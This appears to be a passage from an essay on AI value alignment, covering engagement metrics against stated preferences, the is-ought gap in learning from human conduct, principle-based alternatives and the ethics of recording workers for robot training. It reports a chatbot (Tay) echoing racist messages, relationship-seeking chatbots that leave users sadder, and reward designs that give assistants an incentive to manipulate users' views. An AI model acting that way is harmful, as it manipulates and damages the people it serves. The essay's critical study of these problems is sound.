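As a platform makes its content steadily more compulsive, visits get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit. But longer visits can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.95 by offering content that stays interesting for longer, the user again views 20 items, and the visit is now worth 20. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart.

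The platform in this model aims to make users happy, not to profit, but it mistakes long visits for happiness, so better incentives alone would not fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a normative assumption of their own, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones.

In *The Inversion Problem*, a later article with Jens Ludwig, the same researchers argue that algorithms should infer mental states and not merely predict behaviour (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can turn the return times of sound waves into distances only by knowing how sound travels through water, and an engineer likewise needs psychology to infer preferences from clicks. More click data improves predictions of clicks but does not supply that psychology.

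The problem also affects programs that learn from experts. By one estimate, radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program trained to predict their diagnoses learns from those they made while tired along with the rest, and developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working.

Kleinberg et al. suggest that platforms compare automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. Content that people often click on but rarely finish is probably more tempting than valuable. Platforms can also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply the result to everyone else. Search engines already correct for one such bias, people's tendency to click on whatever is near the top. These methods still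 assume that people's deliberate answers are the better guide to their preferences, and no formal technique yet exists for the general problem.

### Engagement compared with what users say

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how much the two guides differ. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

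Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what these users said they wanted to read about politics.

Asking people what they want does not remove every bias. Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook which found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. This suggests that the feed had learned a reflex that users would reject on reflection. But when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the new selection was less angry and partisan mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Some users seem to deliberately prefer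 not to hear from their political opponents.

In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 designed a feed by choosing posts for an imaginary user. They considered their feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and their feeds had more reliable sources. The researchers excluded four people because their behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

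Feeds that serve some other goal do not automatically make people better off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives that, for example, promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. The alternative feeds very slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but well-being did not change and people reported somewhat more negative experiences. An eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky was more encouraging. According to Northwestern University (2026), more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

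The evidence on chatbots concerns the second premise more directly, because people can keep wanting something that does them no good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity so that its replies did more or less to build a relationship with the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first session, but the difference had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth. People who used the relationship-seeking versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The researchers found no discernible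 benefit to psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use to train chatbots overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. Over a month, the difference in how engaging people found the two versions shrank but did not reverse. A rater comparing two first conversations would therefore have picked the version that people still found more engaging a month later, but overestimated its later advantage.

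*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study was observational, so people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to chatbots for company. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

### Standards that fit a system's role

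Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target even when a machine infers them correctly. A preference only ranks one option above another, while people usually have reasons for their rankings, such as honesty or health. A machine that doesn't know those reasons is unlikely to extend the ranking to new situations in a way the person would endorse.

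Some options may also have no ranking. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or rank them equally.

Letting the reward depend on the context creates an incentive to influence people, as with the system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories. A driving assistant that gets more reward for a good scenic drive than for a good commute has an incentive to persuade the driver to take scenic drives.

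They propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They point out that developers already do something like this, since raters who compare chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than which one they would enjoy. In their view, a good general assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. They accept that a learned reward can work well for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, because people are willing to trade price against quality.

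By this standard, a driving assistant could mention the car's true speed and ask what the driver intends, without first having to find out whether the driver's deepest preference is for speed. But people who disagree about what is good for drivers may also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer only suggestions for the standard and say that society must decide it collectively. An assistant that follows agreed standards would still need to learn each user's preferences to help them.

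### Richer descriptions of what people value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025, goes further and proposes "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why. Someone might choose a career over relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and a list of preferences would record the choice the same way in either case. A thick model would separate values such as love and responsibility from impulses, fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues also think written principles for chatbots lack the necessary structure, because plain text does not specify what a value is or how one value supports another.

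They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also faces a version of their own objection to informed preferences, since somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as an addiction. Their best reply is that they make this decision openly, while a developer who counts clicks makes it without noticing.

There is some evidence that researchers overlook the question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. However, they sampled papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who work with preferences.

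### The case for relying on preferences

The best defence of preferences begins with the fact that choices are observable. If an engineer predicts that a driver will choose the motorway, anyone can check. A claim about the driver's deeper values is much harder to test, and a developer can more easily base it on their own opinions.

The defence also relies on people knowing things about their own lives that nobody else does. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of retirement saving. Enrolling workers in a savings plan by default raises their savings, and in one survey over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. But to make up for the extra saving, a worker might borrow on a credit card or stop travelling to see ageing parents. Whether the worker is better off depends partly on how much those visits matter, and the worker is in the best position to judge that.

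In a programme called Save More Tomorrow, workers instead discussed their goals with a financial consultant. A default would have treated these workers alike, but after the discussion 28 per cent raised their savings immediately, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent decided against any increase.

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to act as consultants, helping people reach the choice they would make on careful reflection. They suggest measuring success by giving a random sample of users further information and suggestions, then seeing how many change their minds. People who have already reached a considered choice should change less often. The test is imperfect, because stubborn or inattentive people would also stick to their choices, and a persuasive suggestion could lead someone to abandon a good one. But the researcher does not need to know in advance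 what each person ought to choose.

This defence is a stronger argument for consulting people than for learning from their past behaviour. If the driver is the best judge of their own life, an assistant should ask before it sets the cruise control to 110, and should accept a correction afterwards. An assistant that relies only on the 70 fast trips gives the driver no chance to call them a mistake.

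## When is it right to copy what people do?

Suppose the assistant asks the driver, who confirms that they read the speedometer correctly, have wanted to arrive early for years and would still want to after careful thought. The assumptions of competence and stable preferences then both hold, and speeding may even be good for the driver. But it also puts the cyclist beyond the bend at risk, and the cyclist has not agreed to that. Whether a car should copy this driver is a moral question that learning more about what the driver wants will not answer.

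### From "people do this" to "the machine should"

In 1740 David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A developer would do the same by arguing that a car should speed on this road because its owner speeds there on 70 trips out of 100. The conclusion follows only if the developer adds a premise, such as that a car should do whatever its owner usually does, which someone then has to defend. Armstrong and Mindermann applied Hume's point to the step from behaviour to wants, but it applies equally to the step from wants to what is right.

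Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that developers who learn values purely from observed conduct commit the *naturalistic fallacy*, by which they mean any attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". G. E. Moore coined the term in 1903 for attempts to define "good" in terms of natural properties such as pleasure. One of the paper's examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. When some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

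A developer could justify copying people with the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people show in their conduct. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. If developers remove the bad conduct from the data, the norms come from the developers' own principles. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate, but the wheelchair might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

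It is often unfair to accuse developers who copy human behavior of bad logic. A developer who trains a policy to imitate careful drivers because careful driving protects people has a moral premise and a valid argument. The accusation is fair when a developer offers the data alone as the justification. In other cases, the better criticism is that developers leave their moral premise unstated, and that the premise is false in its most general form.

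### Facts from observation, norms from principles

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid method. Developers write each of the machine's decisions as an *action plan*, which states an action and the reasons for it. An ethical principle then yields a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation shows whether that statement is true.

Their *generalisation principle* asks whether everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way without undermining those reasons. For an agent a with reasons C and action A, the condition is

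◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. Someone who steals a watch from an open display because they can get away with it fails the test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens when every ambulance driver did the same. Developers could study drivers to find out whether this would happen.

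Kim and colleagues add two more principles. The *utilitarian principle* requires a plan to produce at least as much total expected welfare for everyone affected as any alternative that passes the other tests. The *autonomy principle* forbids an action that the agent must regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

Suppose our driver's plan is to speed whenever the road looks empty and speeding saves time. The plan generalises, because everyone could do this on empty roads and still arrive sooner. It also seems to pass the autonomy test, because the cyclist plans to ride home and the driver can rationally believe that both of them will get there. Kim and colleagues reason the same way about a driver who brakes for a pedestrian when another car is close behind. They argue that braking does not violate the other driver's autonomy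 as long as a collision is avoidable, even if it is likely.

We therefore have to use the utilitarian principle to decide the case. Suppose speeding saves 5 minutes and adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist who has 40 years left to live. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the expected loss is 21 minutes, which is more than the time saved, and speeding is wrong under the principle. If the added risk is one in 10 million, the expected loss is only 2.1 minutes and speeding is acceptable. Crash records could help us estimate the risk, but not decide whether a minute of the cyclist's life counts the same as a minute of the driver's time, or whether the driver may impose the risk at all.

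The method makes such assumptions visible, but someone still has to defend them. Kim and colleagues do not do so at length or claim that their three principles are complete. Their method also needs explicit rules to test, which a cloned neural network does not provide, though they suggest that developers could extract approximate rules from one.

### What custom can show

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) accept that custom can change which actions are right. In some places, drivers pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre could cause a crash. They add that where the practice is standard, drivers may implicitly consent to it by joining the traffic. A self-driving car therefore has to learn the local custom to determine which manoeuvres are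 acceptable.

Some norms exist only because people follow them. Drivers have no reason to drive on the left unless other people do, in which case they have a strong one. Copying works here because almost any moral view favours avoiding collisions, and drivers avoid them by keeping to the same side. This argument does not justify speeding on an empty road, where the driver has nobody to coordinate with. It would be a stronger argument for speeding in dense traffic moving at 110.

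Custom can also be evidence of how one should act. If nearly all local drivers slow down before an unmarked bend, a newcomer should probably do the same. If people have done something openly for a long time and nobody has objected, that is some evidence that it wrongs no one. But the evidence is weak if the people it harms cannot object. Kim and colleagues cite an 1838 convention in Pennsylvania that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. The men who lost that right had no seats at the convention.

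Perhaps the hardest objection for Kim and colleagues to answer is that stated principles come from people too, so it is unclear why they deserve more trust than people's conduct. They answer that what supports a principle is reasoning about what it means to act for a reason, not the number of people who accept it. People still have to judge whether that reasoning is sound, and philosophers disagree about it. But a written principle has a practical advantage, because a cyclist can read it and object before the car is on the road, whereas a habit learned by a cloned policy may be noticed only after an accident.

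### A statistical argument against learning from conduct alone

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, call a method *empirical* if it aims to match observed human behaviour and *prescriptive* if it aims to satisfy axioms chosen in advance. They argue against relying on empirical methods before a system is deployed, for these reasons:

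1. The people whom developers observe are rarely a random sample of the people who matter.
2. The resulting errors do not shrink as the dataset grows, and neither do errors from influences that nobody recorded.
3. People react to systems trained on their behaviour, so their behaviour may change as a result.
4. People often break rules that they accept on reflection, and a system that matches their behaviour will break them too.

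To illustrate the first two points, suppose half of all drivers habitually speed. Only 20 per cent of the speeders agree to carry a tracker, compared with 60 per cent of the other drivers. Speeders then make up 25 per cent of the sample, whether it contains a thousand drivers or ten million.

Rodemann and colleagues' main example of a rule that people accept but break is *transitivity*, which requires someone who prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. They describe a program that automatically records the third preference once it has the first two, so its results are always consistent. However, a mistake in one answer then spreads to others, and a fraudster's preferences can also be transitive.

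Rodemann and colleagues also compare two ways of choosing words from a language model's predictions. The first produced text statistically more similar to human writing, scoring 87 out of 100 against 83, but human judges found the second method's text more coherent in 66 per cent of comparisons and more fluent in 59 per cent. This shows that text can resemble human writing more closely and still please readers less. The result is weaker evidence for doing without observation, because the researchers asked people which text was better.

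Their axioms also depend partly on people's opinions, since they recommend ones that "meet broad social consensus". They acknowledge that learning from human feedback can work well for clearly defined tasks such as summarising text. Their argument is a good warning that data can describe people inaccurately, but Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be remains even when the description is perfect. If a complete census showed that half of all drivers speed, we still couldn't infer from it whether they should.

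### Whose conduct to copy

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, an admissions assessor at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how staff made these choices and adjusted the program until its gradings correlated 90 to 95 per cent with theirs. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that the program gave less favourable scores to women and to people with non-European names. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

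Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but like someone training a clone, he aimed to match past decisions. By that measure the program succeeded. Lowry and Macpherson observed that it reproduced the bias already present in the selection process rather than introducing a new one. Kim and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which Amazon spent four years on a tool for finding talented job applicants and abandoned it because the training data came mostly from men. According to Reuters, the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".

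A more representative sample would have helped if the school had copied a few unusually prejudiced selectors, but not if most selectors shared the prejudice, because averaging does not remove a shared error. If selectors at different schools deduct an average of 4 points for a foreign name, a program trained on all of them learns to deduct about 4. Engineers can correct robot operators who all miss to the left by measuring where the target is. To correct the selectors, someone has to judge, independently of the selectors' decisions, that the right deduction is zero.

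Choosing what to ask people raises the same issue. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Its designers left race out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues point out that this was an ethical choice, and that it made the results a less accurate picture of people's attitudes. The choice is easy to defend, but only with a principle that doesn't come from the answers themselves.

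### Copying admirable people

Developers could instead train a policy to copy a few people of exceptional character. Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) bases an ethical theory on such people, whom she calls *exemplars*. She models the theory on how words such as "gold" work. People could point to samples of gold long before anyone knew its chemistry, and they used the word for whatever had the same nature as the samples. Zagzebski argues that we can likewise identify exemplars through admiration that survives reflection, before we can define goodness, and then learn what virtue is by studying them.

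In 2019 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formal logic for machines that learn from exemplars. The machine classifies a person as an exemplar after recording enough of their admirable actions, then generalises from those actions to a trait. The designers still have to specify which actions count as admirable.

A general objection to learning from exemplars is that nobody can choose them without already having a standard. Kim and colleagues raise this objection against a program trained on the judgements of professional ethicists. To check that ethicists judge well, developers would need to know independently what good judgement is. Experiments have also found that irrelevant factors influence ethicists' moral judgements about as much as other people's.

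Zagzebski can answer that admiration comes first and needs no definition. This avoids strict circularity, but the method is then only as reliable as admiration. One of her examples was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without learning disabilities live together. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. His public kindness may still have been worth copying, but the public record was a poor guide to his character as a whole.

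A clean accident record can be weak evidence that a driver is careful, even though it might seem an objective test. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and average one accident every 40 years, while the rest average one every 20. If accidents occur at random, selecting drivers with ten clean years raises the share of careful drivers only from 50 to 56 per cent. Developers would also have to consider each driver's role, because a good ambulance driver sometimes speeds for reasons that a commuter does not have.

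### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

Copying what people do is only one way to serve them. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished several things an AI system could align with. Suppose our driver gets into a self-driving car and says, "Get me to work as fast as you can."

| Target | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Drives as fast as it can, perhaps at 200 km/h |
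| Intentions | Drives at 110, if that is what the driver meant |
| Revealed preferences | Drives above the limit, as the driver usually does |
| Ideal preferences | Keeps to the limit, if the driver would choose that after learning about a new speed camera |
| Interests | Keeps to the limit, if that is better for the driver, whatever the driver wants |
| Values | Drives at a speed that is justifiable to everyone the trip affects |

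Demonstrations are mainly evidence of revealed preferences. The cyclist's safety counts in its own right only when the target is values. With any other target, it counts only as far as the driver cares about it or benefits from it.

Gabriel wants developers to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. He does not think developers need to discover the one true moral theory. In a summary published by DeepMind (2020), he suggests that voting and broad public deliberation could make these principles legitimate. The Pennsylvania vote shows why it matters who takes part. A vote among car owners would be a poor way to decide how much risk cars may impose on cyclists.

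### What developers owe to demonstrators

The people a machine copies have claims of their own. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She has worn a head-mounted camera there three times, and learned only from NPR's reporter that the recordings would train robots to do her job. She earns $90 a month working from about 9 to 6, six days a week, or roughly 40 cents an hour. By contrast, Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes an Indian woman who films her own housework and earns just over $2 for each hour of video.

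Problems can remain even when people know the purpose of the recordings and are paid for them. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes vendors who agreed to wear cameras for 300 rupees an hour. A tailor named Sushmitha knew a robot might one day take over her work. She said this didn't feel okay, but that she was being paid for it now. If she had refused, she would have lost the money and done little to stop the robots, because developers could film someone else. Her consent also covers only her own recordings, but the robots could affect every tailor.

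The threat to jobs may not be immediate. NPR quotes a critic of the filming and the head of a company that sells such recordings, who both say robots are likely to cost more than workers in India. The company's Indian clients want robots for work they cannot find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees. But Kirubakaran's complaint that nobody told her anything does not depend on whether a robot ever replaces her. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* reports calls for clearer standards on informed consent, data ownership, privacy and fair pay.

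Well-paid office workers have faced a similar problem. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its US employees' work computers. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), the company wanted to teach its models basic computer skills, such as using dropdown menus. Meta told employees in a memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

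At first employees could not opt out. After more than 1,500 signed a petition, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, which included private conversations. Meta paused the programme in June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. It was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta had said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. The company has not said whether it used the recordings to train any models.

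Letting people refuse can make the data less representative, as with the drivers who declined trackers. Developers can respond by offering better pay, recording less or explaining the purpose more clearly. If too few people agree even then, developers may have to accept a worse model, because wanting a better sample does not entitle them to record people who refused.
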